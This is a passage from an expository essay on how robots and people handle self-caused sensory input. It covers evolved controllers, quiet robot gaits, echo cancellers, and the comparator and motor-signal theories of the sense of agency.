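The robot is a disc with a wheel on each side and two light sensors, one pointing 60 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 60 degrees to the right. It has to drive to a single fixed lamp and stay near it. Each wheel's motor has an activity m between −1 (full speed backwards) and 1 (full speed forwards). The sum of the two activities sets the robot's speed, and the difference between them sets how fast it turns.

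Without any disturbance, a sensor's reading is

s = 5 × cos(angle between the sensor's direction and the lamp) / (1 + D²)

where D is the distance to the lamp. The reading is zero if the lamp is more than 90 degrees off to the side. A sensor that points straight at the lamp reads 1 from two units away and 2.5 from one unit away.

Garner and Egbert then let each motor disturb the sensor on its own side. The controller receives

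s′ = λψ(m) + (1 − λ)s

where ψ(m) is the interference from the motor and λ is its share of the input. They set λ to 0.5 in all three tests with interference. If the lamp gives a reading of 1 and the interference is 0.8, the controller receives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. A controller that predicted the interference could subtract 0.4, double the remainder and recover the correct reading of 1.

The controller consists of ten artificial neurons. Two receive the sensor inputs, two drive the motors, and six connect them. Each neuron follows the rule

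τ × rate of change of y = −y + weighted sum of the other neurons' outputs + sensor input

where y is the neuron's activation and τ sets how slowly it reacts. Only the two sensor neurons receive a sensor input. Networks of this kind can approximate smooth processes such as the interference. The motor neurons also send signals back to the six connecting neurons, which gives the network an efference copy it could use for prediction.

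The search starts with 50 controllers with random settings. In each generation, the program pairs them up, tests them with the lamp in four positions around the starting point, and replaces the loser of each pair with a slightly altered copy of the winner. The score is

sum of t × (distance to the lamp at time t)² / sum of t

and the lower score wins. Distance counts for more late in the trial, and the score rewards nothing except closeness to the lamp.

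Garner and Egbert first ran the search without interference. The best controller drives the robot backwards while it detects no light and forwards once it does. As the robot backs past the lamp, the light suddenly reaches its right sensor at close range. The robot then drives forwards, turning gently to the left, until the lamp is behind it again. By repeating this, it stays near the lamp far longer than the trials lasted. Garner and Egbert used the controllers from this search to start three more searches, each with a different kind of interference.

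### What evolved with each kind of interference

With threshold interference, ψ is about 1 when a motor's activity exceeds 0.5 in either direction, and almost zero otherwise. The best controller avoided the interference at its left sensor by slowing down. Its left motor stayed between −0.42 and −0.32, whereas the ancestor's had ranged from −0.96 to 0.10. This counted against it, because the score rewards reaching the lamp quickly. Subtracting the interference would have let the robot keep driving as fast as before.

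The right motor stayed below the threshold only some of the time. For seven of the 12 lamp positions tested, the robot moved back and forth beside the lamp much as its ancestor had, with almost no interference. For the other five, it kept what Garner and Egbert call "one eye on the prize", circling the lamp at a distance and always driving forwards. Its left sensor faced the lamp. Its right motor ran well above the threshold but disturbed only the right sensor, which faced away.

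The second kind of interference is the square of the motor activity, ψ(m) = m², so the robot cannot move without causing some. The left motor's activity again stayed within a narrow range. The right motor's activity did not, but its strongest interference came when it did no harm. When the robot backed past the lamp and the right sensor's reading jumped, the controller responded with a burst of right motor activity, which raised the sensor's input further. If the lamp alone gives a reading of 3 and the motor's activity jumps to 0.8, the input rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.82. This increase reinforced the response that the light had already triggered, so the controller did not need to distinguish the interference from the light.

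The motor and sensor could have excited each other in a runaway loop, but driving forwards moves the sensor out of the light, and the motor response soon fades even if the sensor's input stays high.

Garner and Egbert then removed the interference from this robot. It failed to approach the lamp in 10 of the 12 positions and stayed near the lamp in only one of the other two, which suggests that the interference had been more than a nuisance. The caption for this result describes removing all the interference, although the main text mentions only the left sensor.

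This failure alone does not rule out prediction, because a controller that subtracts predicted interference also goes wrong when the interference is missing, as in Kornmüller's experiment with paralysed eye muscles. The change in how the robot drove is better evidence against prediction, since subtracting the interference would have made that change unnecessary.

In the third test, the interference rises and falls between 0 and 1, faster when the motor works harder. Even a steady motor causes changing interference, so the robot cannot hold it at a constant level. The evolved solution relies on a neuron's output having a maximum. The search raised the *bias* of the sensor neurons, a constant that the network adds to their activation, from −0.75 and 0.99 to 4.67 and 3.73. With these higher biases, their output reached its maximum only at the peaks of the interference in the dark, but stayed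 there even during the troughs in the light.

Suppose a neuron's output is at its maximum whenever its input is 0.4 or more. Interference alone makes the input vary between 0 and 0.5, so it falls below 0.4 in every cycle. If light adds another 0.5, the input varies between 0.5 and 1. An output that stays at its maximum for more than a full cycle therefore indicates light.

This works only if the interference changes much faster than the light, and it could be about ten times as fast. The robot increased the difference by running its motors harder, which sped up the interference, and by passing the lamp more slowly, which made each period of light last longer. However, it cannot detect a flash so short that it fits within a single peak.

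### Whether the task was too simple

Critics could object that this task is too simple to need prediction. Garner and Egbert discuss the objection using an idea from the philosophers Clark and Toribio, who call a problem *representation-hungry* if it seems to require an internal model. Some of these problems involve things that are absent or merely possible. A second kind requires a system to respond differently to nearly identical inputs, or similarly to very different ones. Telling a self-caused signal from an external one seems to be a problem of the second kind if the two are identical at the sensor.

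Garner and Egbert agree that their task is not representation-hungry, and consider this one of their main results. They accept that a system may need an internal model to distinguish identical inputs. But a robot that moves freely can often avoid this problem. Its movements affect both the interference and the light reaching its sensors, so it can make the two signals different enough to separate without a prediction.

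They suspect that laboratory experiments hide this possibility. In the *force-matching* experiment, a device presses on a participant's finger, and the participant tries to reproduce the force by pressing the finger with the other hand. People consistently press too hard, which suggests that a touch they cause themselves feels weaker. But the participants can do little except press, so they cannot solve the problem by moving differently.

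A simulated robot by Beer and Williams illustrates the same point with memory. It had to remember a cue and compare it with a later one. When it could move, it used its position relative to its surroundings to remember the first cue. Its neurons retained the information only when the researchers stopped it from moving during that cue.

The reply refutes the claim that self-caused input always requires prediction, but it doesn't show how often a robot can manage without prediction. The search made small changes to a controller that already worked, so it favoured adjustments to existing behaviour. Garner and Egbert suggest that a controller that predicts self-caused input and subtracts it was much further from this starting controller than the solutions that evolved. They are also unsure whether avoidance would work with many sensors and motors, although prediction would become harder too.

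Timing is useful in fewer cases. It helped the simulated robot because each light sensor outputs a single number, which the motor could push in the same direction as the light. Motor noise that coincides with a spoken word does not make the word clearer. ASIMO also could not control when people spoke to it, so it could not make speech and motor noise differ as the simulated robot did with light and interference.

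### Robots that walk more quietly

Walking robots can avoid much of their noise by changing their gait. Engineers usually do this for people nearby, and it can affect the safety of blind people. Yu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed guide-dog users in *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots*. These users rely on sounds such as approaching vehicles and echoes from walls. The four-legged Unitree Go1 is about as loud as a vacuum cleaner when it trots, so it could mask these sounds.

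One controller makes a legged robot quieter by having it take fewer, longer steps. At 1 metre per second, each step covers 32 centimetres instead of 12. The controller also uses 65% of each leg swing to lower the foot, so that it lands more gently. At speeds of 0.6 to 1.2 metres per second, the robot was nearly 10 decibels quieter than with the manufacturer's controller, or about a tenth of the sound power. Slow steps make it harder to balance, so the controller recalculates the forces on the feet 400 to 500 times per second.

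This controller does predict how the body would move over roughly the next 0.6 seconds, and it chooses forces that keep the body on course. But it does not predict sound. The engineers made the robot quieter by choosing slow steps and soft landings in advance.

Cao, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Acoustic Noise*, used reinforcement learning to train a quieter gait for the same robot. The sound of an impact increases with the speed of the foot as it lands, so the training penalises

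e^φ × (downward speed of the foot)²

where φ rises from 0 when the foot leaves the ground to 1 when it lands. The same speed therefore costs 2.7 times as much just before landing as just after lift-off. An adjustable setting makes the robot favour either speed or quietness. The system also includes a forward model, but it predicts the readings of the robot's body sensors and not the sound of its feet.

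In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained Sony's robot dog aibo to walk quietly, but it sometimes learned to stand still, since this makes no footsteps. They solved this by training it to walk first and then increasing the penalty on foot speed fivefold. In simulation, the average speed of the feet on contact fell from 0.42 to 0.12 metres per second. A microphone in the real robot's head, about 10 centimetres from its feet, picked up less noise than with either of Sony's own controllers. This should help the robot's hearing as well as its owner's comfort. However, the quiet gait was the worst of those tested at climbing slopes, while the loudest gait climbed a slope of 7 degrees.

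*QuietWalk* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that needed a prediction only while it was learning to walk. During training, a neural network estimated the force of each foot on the ground from the positions, speeds and accelerations of the joints, and the training program penalised large forces. The finished controller walked without these estimates. The evolved light-seeking controllers are similar in that they adapted to the interference during the search, so they did not have to work out a new correction for each movement.

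| Study | Robot | Microphone | Reduction in average noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Go1, four legs | At a person's ear | Nearly 10 dB compared with the manufacturer's controller |
| Cao and colleagues | Go1, four legs | On the robot, 30 cm above the ground | 14.2 dB compared with the manufacturer's controller, 7.8 dB compared with another trained gait |
| Hu and colleagues | G1, two legs | At each leg, 15 cm above the ground | 7.2 dB compared with a gait trained without the force penalty |

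The microphone positions, floors and speeds differed, so the table does not show which method is best. Cao and colleagues also took their measurements with the setting that favours quietness, which slows the robot.

A drone has less freedom to be quiet because its propellers have to keep turning. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone that detects obstacles with ultrasound, which its propellers also produce. Even with a neural network that removes noise, the drone could not consistently detect obstacles more than half a metre away. A physical shield extended its range from one metre to two. The shield stops some of the noise before it reaches the sensor, unlike a predictive filter.

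### Using the noise to find walls and measure movement

Propeller noise also reflects off nearby walls, so its echo contains information about the surroundings. Saqib, Deleforge and Jensen (2021), in *Detecting Acoustic Reflectors Using a Robot's Ego-Noise*, model the microphone signal as

y(t) = x(t) + α × x(t − Δ) + background noise

Here x is the noise that travels straight from the rotors to the microphone, α is the relative strength of the echo, and Δ is its delay. The program subtracts x and compares the remainder with copies of x at different delays. The delay that fits best gives the distance to the wall:

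distance = speed of sound × Δ / 2

The echo from a wall half a metre away arrives about 2.9 milliseconds after the direct sound. In a simulated room, using a recording of real rotors as the noise source, the method could measure distances up to about 1 metre. At half a metre and with little background noise, every estimate was within 10% of the correct delay. An earlier method that used a loudspeaker on the drone gradually failed when the rotor noise was more than 10 decibels louder than the test sound.

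Saqib and colleagues assumed that the program had an exact copy of the direct noise, which would be hard to achieve on a real drone. Their method therefore still relies on subtraction, but the echo it keeps is also reafference, since it is the drone's own noise coming back from the wall.

*Blind as a bat* (2023) describes tests on two real robots, the small wheeled e-puck and the Crazyflie drone. Both robots located walls from the echoes of a buzzer, and the drone's distance estimates were accurate to about 8 centimetres. Propeller noise was still a disturbance in these tests, and using it instead of the buzzer was an idea for future work. Neither study shows a real drone finding a wall from its propeller noise.

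Ego-noise also contains information about the robot's movement. Saqib and colleagues describe how Marchegiani and Newman estimated a robot's motion from sound, which, unlike visual odometry, is not affected by changes in lighting. They also describe *How do I sound like*, in which Pico and colleagues experimented with a wheeled robot. A forward model of the robot's noise could be used to identify its pattern of speed and to detect a change in the slope of the floor. A filter that removed all the motor noise would have discarded this information.

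A robot's success in coping with self-caused input is thus poor evidence that it predicts that input. A robot that understands speech while walking might subtract the expected sound of its footsteps, or it might simply walk softly. Removing the noise would not show whether a robot predicts it either, because a robot that subtracts the noise and one that has come to rely on it can both fail when it is absent. Researchers would have to examine the controller to find out whether it contains the prediction that a comparator needs.

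## What the comparator theory asks for, and which machines supply it

According to the comparator theory, people have a sense of agency when the sensory feedback from a movement matches the prediction their brains made from the motor command. The theory grew out of research on schizophrenia, in which some patients feel that an outside force controls their actions. *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) quotes one such patient: "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them."

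These patients intend the movement, carry it out normally and know that it happened. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that they are unaware of the predicted position of the limb. People usually become aware of starting a movement about 80 milliseconds before the limb moves, so this awareness cannot come from feedback. A patient who lacks the prediction notices the movement but does not feel that he started it. Frith (2004) writes in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions* that active movements feel like passive ones to such patients.

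Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert had set out this explanation earlier, in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action* (2000). They write that people know the state of their own bodies from two sources: signals from the skin and muscles, and the stream of motor commands. In a robot, the joint encoder signals correspond roughly to the muscle signals, and copies of the motor commands correspond to the command stream.

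These papers mainly explain how people lose the sense of agency. The claim that a match between prediction and feedback produces it came later. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, trace the first explicit statement of this link to a 2005 paper by the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard. In Haggard's 2017 version, a difference of zero between prediction and feedback means that the person caused the event.

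### Four conditions

For a machine, the theory amounts to four conditions:

1. The machine uses a signal derived from its motor command, and not just a measurement of the resulting movement.
2. A forward model turns this signal into a prediction of sensory input.
3. A comparator measures how far the actual input departs from the prediction.
4. The machine treats input that matches the prediction differently from input that does not.

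A very simple program could meet the last two conditions with a threshold θ:

mismatch = |actual input − predicted input|

The program classifies the input as self-caused if the mismatch is θ or less, and as external if it is greater. The threshold has to allow for sensor noise and errors in the forward model.

A single label for the whole input is too crude when self-caused and external signals overlap. Suppose a robot predicts motor noise of (8, 4, 0) in three frequency bands and measures (8, 6, 6) because somebody is speaking. The totals do not match, so the program would classify all of the sound as external, including the motor noise. Comparing each band separately would classify the first as the robot's own noise and the third as external, but the second contains both. Subtraction handles the second band better because it estimates how much of the sound comes from each source.

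The conditions do not include consciousness. *The Elusive Experience of Agency* (Briscoe, 2011) describes a match as producing only a nonconscious "registration of agency". Whether this leads to an experience depends on other factors, such as attention. When someone walks to a shop while thinking about something else, the comparators may register every step as self-caused without the walker being aware of it. A robot's minimal sense of agency, understood functionally, would be a registration of this kind.

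Blakemore and colleagues also describe a comparison, made before the movement, between the predicted outcome and the desired one. Many robot controllers do something similar, including the one Yu and colleagues used for quiet walking. This comparison helps the robot move well but gives it no information about who caused a sensation.

### Which robots meet the conditions

In this table, subtraction counts as a comparison only if the size of the mismatch is available as a measurement or determines how strongly the machine responds.

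| System | Uses its command | Predicts sensory input | Measures the mismatch | Acts on the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMO's noise templates | No, joint sensors | Yes | No | No |
| Transfer-DiT, the filter for walking robots | No | No | No | No |
| iCub, command-based gaze | Yes | Only how the fixation point moves | No | No |
| iCub, gyroscope-based gaze | No | No | No | No |
| ARMAR-III's gaze | No, joint sensors | Yes | Yes | Yes, its reflexes correct it |
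| Drone that dodges balls | No, gyroscope | Yes, for rotation | Yes | Yes, it dodges |
| Mars rovers' slip check | Yes | Only the distance travelled | Yes | Yes, the rover stops |
| RunBot with forward models | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes, it changes its gait |
| NAO predicting its arm's appearance | No, joint sensors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ego-Foresight | Yes | Yes | Only in training | Only in training |
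| Humanoid by Michel and colleagues | Yes | Only when movement will appear | Yes | Yes, it identifies its body |

The NAO experiment meets only two of the four conditions, although its designers presented it as a model of the sense of agency. The slip check, which engineers built to keep rovers from getting stuck, meets all four if a predicted distance counts as a prediction of sensory input. The humanoid by Michel and colleagues also meets all four, but it predicts only the timing of a movement.

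The entries for RunBot are generous, because its hand-set forward models predict little detail. But the accelerometer signal left after subtraction can trigger the change of gait, so the mismatch affects behaviour.

### Moving the robot by hand

Several of these systems fail to meet the comparator theory's requirements only because they use measured movement instead of the motor command. The two differ when a person moves the robot's arm or head, because the sensors then register movement that the robot did not command.

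The two versions of the iCub's gaze program give the clearest contrast. If a person turns the robot's torso at 20 degrees per second while its motors are off, the gyroscope measures the same head rotation as in a commanded turn, so the gyroscope-based version moves the eyes and neck to compensate. The command-based version receives commanded torso speeds of zero, so it calculates a correction of zero and the image slides at about 77 pixels per second.

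Roncone and colleagues shook the torso by hand only when testing the gyroscope-based version. The command-based version's response to shaking is an inference from its formula, but a fairly safe one, since the formula contains no measurement of outside disturbances.

Although the command-based version responds differently to the two kinds of movement, it does not detect that somebody else is moving the robot. It simply fails to steady the image. To detect the push, a program would have to use the commands to predict the gyroscope reading and then compare the two:

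| Situation | Predicted from commands | Gyroscope reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot turns its torso | 20°/s | 20°/s | 0 |
| A person turns the torso | 0 | 20°/s | 20°/s |
| The robot tries to turn, but a person holds it still | 20°/s | 0 | −20°/s |

The iCub had everything it needed for this comparison but did not make it. ARMAR-III did, with joint speeds in place of commands.

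Applied to the other machines, the test gives these results:

| System | What a person does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMO's noise templates | Moves the arm | Subtracts the same template as for its own movement |
| Transfer-DiT | Moves a leg | Removes whatever resembles the robot's usual noise |
| ARMAR-III | Turns the neck | Predicts the image motion, so the reflexes do not respond |
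| ARMAR-III | Pushes the whole robot | Its reflexes respond |
| Dodging drone | Twists the drone | Removes the image motion as in its own turns |
| NAO | Lifts the arm | Predicts the arm in its new position, so only the person's hand adds to the error |
| Ego-Foresight | Moves the arm | Predicts no movement, but does not use the error to act |
| Mars rover | Pulls it back during a drive | Measures slip and may stop |
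| RunBot | Tips it backwards | Has no command that predicts the signal, so the reflex responds |
| Humanoid by Michel and colleagues | Lifts the arm | Does not identify the arm as its own |

Most of these results are also inferred from the systems' inputs, though Habra and colleagues came close to testing the push on ARMAR-III when they turned its wheeled base. RunBot is a difficult case because a person who moved one of its legs could trigger a reflex, and thus a motor command. The robot would then treat some of the resulting signals as self-generated.

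Even a complete comparator can be wrong about who caused a movement. If a robot commands a movement while its motor is disconnected, and a person moves the arm along the commanded path at the right moment, the feedback matches the prediction and the comparator would register the movement as self-caused. Christensen and Grünbaum tried to create a similar illusion in people.

### The echo canceller in a speakerphone

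A speakerphone meets the four conditions better than most of these robots do. Its microphone picks up the caller's voice from the phone's own loudspeaker, along with any voices in the room. If the phone transmitted all of this, the caller would hear an echo of their own words. An *echo canceller* predicts the loudspeaker's contribution and subtracts it.

The phone has an exact copy of the signal it sends to the loudspeaker, which corresponds to a robot's motor command. The sound reaches the microphone directly and again after bouncing off the table and walls. The predicted echo is therefore a sum of delayed copies:

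p(n) = w(0) × x(n) + w(1) × x(n − 1) + … + w(L − 1) × x(n − L + 1)

Here x(n) is the loudspeaker signal at sample n, w(k) is the strength of the echo that arrives k samples later, and L is the number of weights. At 8,000 samples per second, a filter needs 1,024 weights to cover echoes that last 128 milliseconds. With s(n) as the microphone signal, the residual is

e(n) = s(n) − p(n)

The correct weights depend on the room, so the phone has to learn them during the call. A common method, *normalised least mean squares*, adjusts every weight after each sample:

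new w(k) = w(k) + μ × e(n) × x(n − k) / [x(n)² + x(n − 1)² + … + x(n − L + 1)²]

The setting μ determines how fast the filter learns. Weight k changes most when the residual is large and the loudspeaker signal was strong k samples earlier. Dividing by the recent energy of the loudspeaker signal keeps loud speech from causing excessive changes. Practical programs also add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero during silence.

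Suppose a filter has a single weight, whose correct value is 0.5, and the loudspeaker signal stays at 2, so the echo at the microphone is 1. The weight starts at 0 and the step size μ is 0.5. The first residual is 1, so the weight rises to 0.25. The next residual is 0.5, and the weight rises to 0.375. The residual halves at every step.

If somebody in the room now speaks and adds 3 to the microphone signal, the residual is 4 − 0.75 = 3.25. The filter treats this as prediction error and raises the weight to about 1.19, more than twice the correct value. To prevent this, phones use a *double-talk detector*, which checks whether somebody in the room and the caller are speaking at once. One type compares the microphone signal with the predicted echo. While the two agree, the filter keeps learning, and many phones suppress the faint echo that remains. When the microphone picks up much more than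 the predicted echo, the filter stops learning and the phone transmits the local voice.

The detector has the same weakness as the robots' prediction errors. If somebody moves the phone, the echoes change and the residual rises. A crude detector registers this as a voice and stops the filter from learning when it has to adapt to the new echoes.

The phone's action is to play sound, so the equivalent of someone else moving a robot's arm is playing sound from another source. The phone passes this test when the source is a radio in the room, because nothing in the loudspeaker signal predicts the radio's sound, which therefore remains in the residual. A second phone on the same call plays the same voice as the first. If its sound arrives with a steady delay within the period that the filter covers, the filter learns to predict and remove it, so the first phone treats the second phone's sound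 as its own echo.

Few people would say that a speakerphone has a sense of agency, so the four conditions may be too weak. We could also require the machine to choose its own actions, since the phone just plays what the caller says. But this would also exclude many of the robots. The iCub's torso followed a sequence that its engineers had specified, and the early Mars rovers carried out drives that people on Earth had ordered.

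The alternative is to accept the verdict in a limited sense. The phone has an internal state that depends on whether the microphone signal fits its own output, and it acts on this state. In Briscoe's terms, it would register agency without any experience. Accepting this seems more consistent than making an exception for telephones, but it means that meeting the conditions is not much of an achievement. A machine can meet them by sorting one kind of signal for one purpose and, as the second phone shows, can do so without identifying the actual cause.

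### Whether attenuation is evidence of agency

Psychologists have often used sensory attenuation as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. If the brain weakens the sensations it predicts from its own motor commands, a weaker sensation should indicate that the person registered causing it. However, attenuation and the sense of agency do not always occur together.

In one experiment described by Blakemore and colleagues, participants moved a robotic arm with their left hand, which caused a second, foam-tipped arm to stroke their right palm. The researchers delayed the second arm by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more ticklish the stroke felt, but no participant noticed the delays. A mismatch that participants were unaware of therefore reduced attenuation.

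In a typical hearing experiment, as Kiepe and colleagues describe it, participants press a key to produce a tone, then hear the same tone from a computer and compare the loudness. They usually judge their own tone to be quieter. But Reznik and colleagues found this only for loud tones. Participants perceived faint tones as louder when they had produced them.

Other researchers measure electrical activity at the scalp. A tone causes a negative deflection called the N1 after about 100 milliseconds and a positive one called the P2 after about 200. Both are often smaller for tones that people produce themselves. Timm and colleagues taught participants to expect a tone a fixed time after a button press, such as 200 milliseconds, then sometimes played it sooner. When the tone played with no delay, it seemed to come before the press, and participants no longer felt they had caused it. The N1 reduction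 did not depend on these judgements, but the P2 reduction was related to them.

Egan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *I, You, Robot*, tested whether the response depends on who produces the tone. They analysed data from 40 people. In some blocks the participants pressed a button themselves, and in others they watched videos of a hand pressing it. The hand was either human or robotic, and the researchers told participants that either another person or a computer controlled the robotic hand. In all these conditions, the tone followed 300 milliseconds after the press. Egan and colleagues subtracted the brain's response to the same events without a tone, then compared the results with the response to tones that came at unpredictable times:

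| Who produced the tone | N1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Not reduced | Reduced, more than in any other condition |
| A human hand | Reduced | Reduced |
| A robotic hand controlled by a person | Reduced | Reduced |
| A robotic hand controlled by a computer | No significant reduction | Reduced |

The P2 was smaller even when participants believed a computer had produced the tone, so a smaller P2 does not by itself show that people attribute a sound to themselves. The three video conditions did not differ significantly, so the N1 results only tentatively suggest that the brain distinguishes human agents from computers. Participants' own tones did not reduce the N1, which is unusual and may be due to the 300-millisecond delay.

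The experiment also could not reliably detect P2 differences smaller than about 1.18 microvolts. The difference between the human hand and unpredictable tones was 1.52 microvolts, but the difference between the human and computer-controlled hands was only 0.12. Only 17 of the 40 participants identified the agent as instructed in every condition. The larger reduction for people's own tones still suggests that producing a sound has some effect beyond making it predictable.

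Kiepe and colleagues mention a more basic problem. A sound that seems quieter because the listener caused it may be hard to distinguish from an external sound that really is quieter. The brain would need some other information to identify the source.

Christensen and Grünbaum add that attenuation and agency should respond to a match in opposite ways. The better the prediction fits, the weaker the sensation becomes, but the stronger the sense of agency is supposed to be. A brain that used the same signal for both would need a further step to turn a small difference into a strong sign of agency, and they know of no proposal for one. In a robot, this step is easy to add. For example, a program could calculate

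match = 1 / (1 + mismatch)

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and approaches 0 for a very poor one. But the engineer does have to add it, because a filter can reduce noise without it.

Attenuation is even weaker evidence in robots than in people, because Transfer-DiT and the physical shield on the drone in *Saranga* both reduce a robot's own noise without using its commands.

### The motor signal alone

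Christensen and Grünbaum propose a simpler explanation of the sense of agency. They distinguish the *narrow* sense, which concerns one's own bodily movements, such as lifting a finger, from the *broad* sense, which also includes effects on the surroundings, such as ringing a doorbell. In their *motor-signal model*, the motor command or its efference copy is enough for the narrow sense. A comparator may weaken this sense when something goes wrong, but a match is not necessary.

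They argue that most experiments cannot distinguish between the two models because they study tones, lines on screens and other external effects of movements. A forward model can plausibly predict how a moving finger will feel. To predict a doorbell, it would also need to learn how the bell works and how long it takes to ring, since the same finger movement could instead switch on a light.

The experiments tested the models with a device that could lift a person's fingers. If a match is enough for a sense of agency, people should sometimes believe they moved when the device lifted their finger at the moment they expected to move. In the first experiment, nine participants lifted their left index finger when they saw a green light and kept it still when they saw a yellow one. Four fifths of the lights were green, so participants were always ready to move. In half the trials, the device lifted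 the finger at about the time the participant would have lifted it. Electrodes on the forearm recorded whether the participant's own muscles were active.

There were 3,600 trials, about 720 of them with a yellow light. In just 11 of these, participants said they had moved although their muscles had been inactive, and this happened more often when the device had not moved the finger. In 27 other yellow-light trials, they denied having moved although their muscles had been active.

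In the second experiment, a signal told participants which finger to prepare to move, and a later signal sometimes told them to move a different one. The device could then lift the finger they had prepared to move but no longer intended to. The 14 participants included in the analysis almost never mistook this for their own movement.

Christensen and Grünbaum consider these results more likely under the motor-signal model, but acknowledge that failing to produce an illusion proves little. The device may have moved the finger slightly too early or too late for a good match. In the second experiment, it always moved the finger 250 milliseconds after the final signal, while people's reaction times vary.

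Phantom limbs are harder to explain without predictions. Some people who have lost an arm can at first feel themselves moving it, but this ability often fades. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that the forward model gradually learns that the commands no longer produce movement. If the command alone were enough to produce the feeling, the feeling should last as long as the commands continue. However, feeling a limb move is not quite the same as feeling that one is moving it.

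It is also unclear where in the brain the efference copy originates. When a magnetic pulse to the primary motor cortex makes a person's muscles move, a touch caused by that movement feels as ticklish as one from outside. Christensen and Grünbaum infer that the copy comes from an earlier stage of planning. In a robot, engineers decide where to take the copy from. If they take it from the planning program and a fault in the motor driver then moves the arm, the robot has no copy of a command for this movement and would treat it as imposed from outside.

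Many machines satisfy the motor-signal model, since they only need access to a record of their commands. Some simple speakerphones turn off the microphone while the loudspeaker is playing, without predicting the echo. An animal does much the same when its corollary discharge briefly blocks its senses. A robot that relied only on such a record would not mistake an imposed arm movement for its own. But if somebody held the arm still while the robot tried to move it, the robot would register a movement that never happened. The record also could not show whether the robot had opened a door.

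### Prediction error that falls over time

Some philosophers think the sense of agency depends on prediction error that falls over time because the person keeps adjusting the movement, rather than on a match at a single moment. Someone who carries a full cup across a crowded room has to correct many small errors and may feel very much in control, while an easy walk produces excellent matches but little feeling of doing anything.

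Suppose somebody repeatedly jogs your elbow while you draw a line, and the prediction error at successive moments is

8, 4, 2, 9, 5, 2

With a threshold of 3, a comparator would register the movement as yours only at the third and sixth moments. On the falling-error account, you remain the agent throughout, because you reduce the error again after each disturbance. If the error instead rose from 8 to 9, 11 and 14, you would lose the sense of controlling your hand.

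Unlike the comparator theory, this account does not have to explain how a difference of zero could produce a positive feeling. It also explains why difficult actions can feel strongly like one's own. But it rests mostly on everyday examples and new interpretations of older studies. In one of these studies, by Fourneret and Jeannerod, participants drew on a tablet without seeing their hand, while a screen showed a distorted version of the line. They corrected for considerable distortions without noticing, which is a problem for the account because it means that falling error does not always lead to a feeling of control. Supporters reply that the feeling arises only when automatic corrections are no longer enough.

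How a machine reduces the error matters. In the echo canceller, the error fell from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 only because the filter improved its prediction; the phone did not change what it was playing. ARMAR-III comes closer to fitting the comparator theory because its reflexes respond to the mismatch by moving the eyes. The Curiosity rover also comes closer when it corrects its course after measuring its position.

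The falling-error account also changes how to interpret the imposed-movement test. When a person pushes ARMAR-III, the resulting image motion counts as external under the comparator theory. Under the falling-error account, the robot could still be the agent of its gaze, since it keeps its eyes steady despite the push. But many ordinary motor controllers also return an arm to its target after a push. If adding a forward model is enough to make them agents, this criterion is no stricter than the one the speakerphone meets.

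## The objection that a match is not enough, and the replies

A speakerphone can compare its microphone signal with a predicted echo and act on the result, yet few people would say it has a sense of agency. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues give a reason that applies equally to robots. A comparator can establish that two signals match, but a sense of agency requires representing that one's own action caused an event.

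They do not deny that adults compare predictions with feedback, or that adults tend to feel agency when the two match, but they object when researchers extend the comparator model to infants and robots. Adults in an experiment already understand causes and distinguish themselves from other people, so psychologists can study when the feeling of agency occurs without explaining everything that makes it possible. An infant or a robot may lack some of the other things the feeling depends on. A match could therefore be a condition under which adults feel agency without being a mechanism that can produce the feeling.

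### From equality to causation

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues define the sense of agency as the feeling that one's own action caused an event in the outside world. They set aside what this feels like and ask only what a system has to represent. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system with a sense of agency must represent the content "my action a caused event e".
2. This content includes a causal relation, cause(a, e), and an ownership predicate, mine(a), which marks the action as the system's own.
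3. Detecting a match gives the system at most the content equal(prediction, observation), which includes neither a cause nor an owner.
4. The system therefore needs a further inference to get from the match to the causal content.

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup and predicts that the cup will slide 10 centimetres. Just before the robot's hand arrives, a person nudges the cup and it slides 10 centimetres. The prediction matches the observation, as it would have if the robot had pushed the cup.

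The words "at most" allow for an even simpler comparator. A program may send signals down one of two paths depending on the size of a difference, without any part of the system representing that a prediction was right or wrong. Adding sensors does not make a match enough either. Joint encoders can detect that the arm moved, but the arm often moves while a sound comes from somewhere else, so the robot still has to infer whether the movement caused the sound.

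Zaadnoordijk and colleagues concede that theorists may never have meant a match alone to be sufficient. They criticize how researchers use the model in practice. One of their examples is a robot head built by Pitti and colleagues in 2009. Its neural network strengthened the connections between movements and images that regularly occurred together, and the designers used the accuracy of its predictions as a measure of agency.

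### Three readings of the ego-noise robot

The argument's main test case is the humanoid of 2016, which predicted its own motor noise better than another robot's. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues ask how this robot could tell that the well-predicted noise was its own, and consider three answers:

- It cannot tell. The program sorts sounds by how well they fit the prediction, and the researchers interpret the two groups as "self" and "other".
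- The researchers built the labels "self" and "other" into the program, which still only sorts the sounds.
- The robot infers from the match that its own earlier action caused the sound, and that it is a distinct entity in the world.

Only a robot that makes this inference could have a sense of agency. In such a robot, the inference would produce the sense of agency, and the match would serve as evidence for the inference.

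They compare mere sorting to a factory machine, described by the psychologist Jean Mandler, that separates nuts from bolts by calculating the ratio of each part's diameter to its perimeter. Even if it never makes a mistake, nobody would conclude that it has a concept of nuts and bolts. By the same reasoning, painting "nuts" on one of the bins would not give the machine the concept.

Sorting alone can explain everything reported about the 2016 experiment. The researchers, not the program, concluded that a large error could indicate another individual.

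### What the further inference would involve

The missing step need not be long. Suppose a robot's prediction matches 90% of the sounds it causes and 10% of the sounds from other sources, and both kinds are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the robot caused a sound that matches:

P(self | match) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

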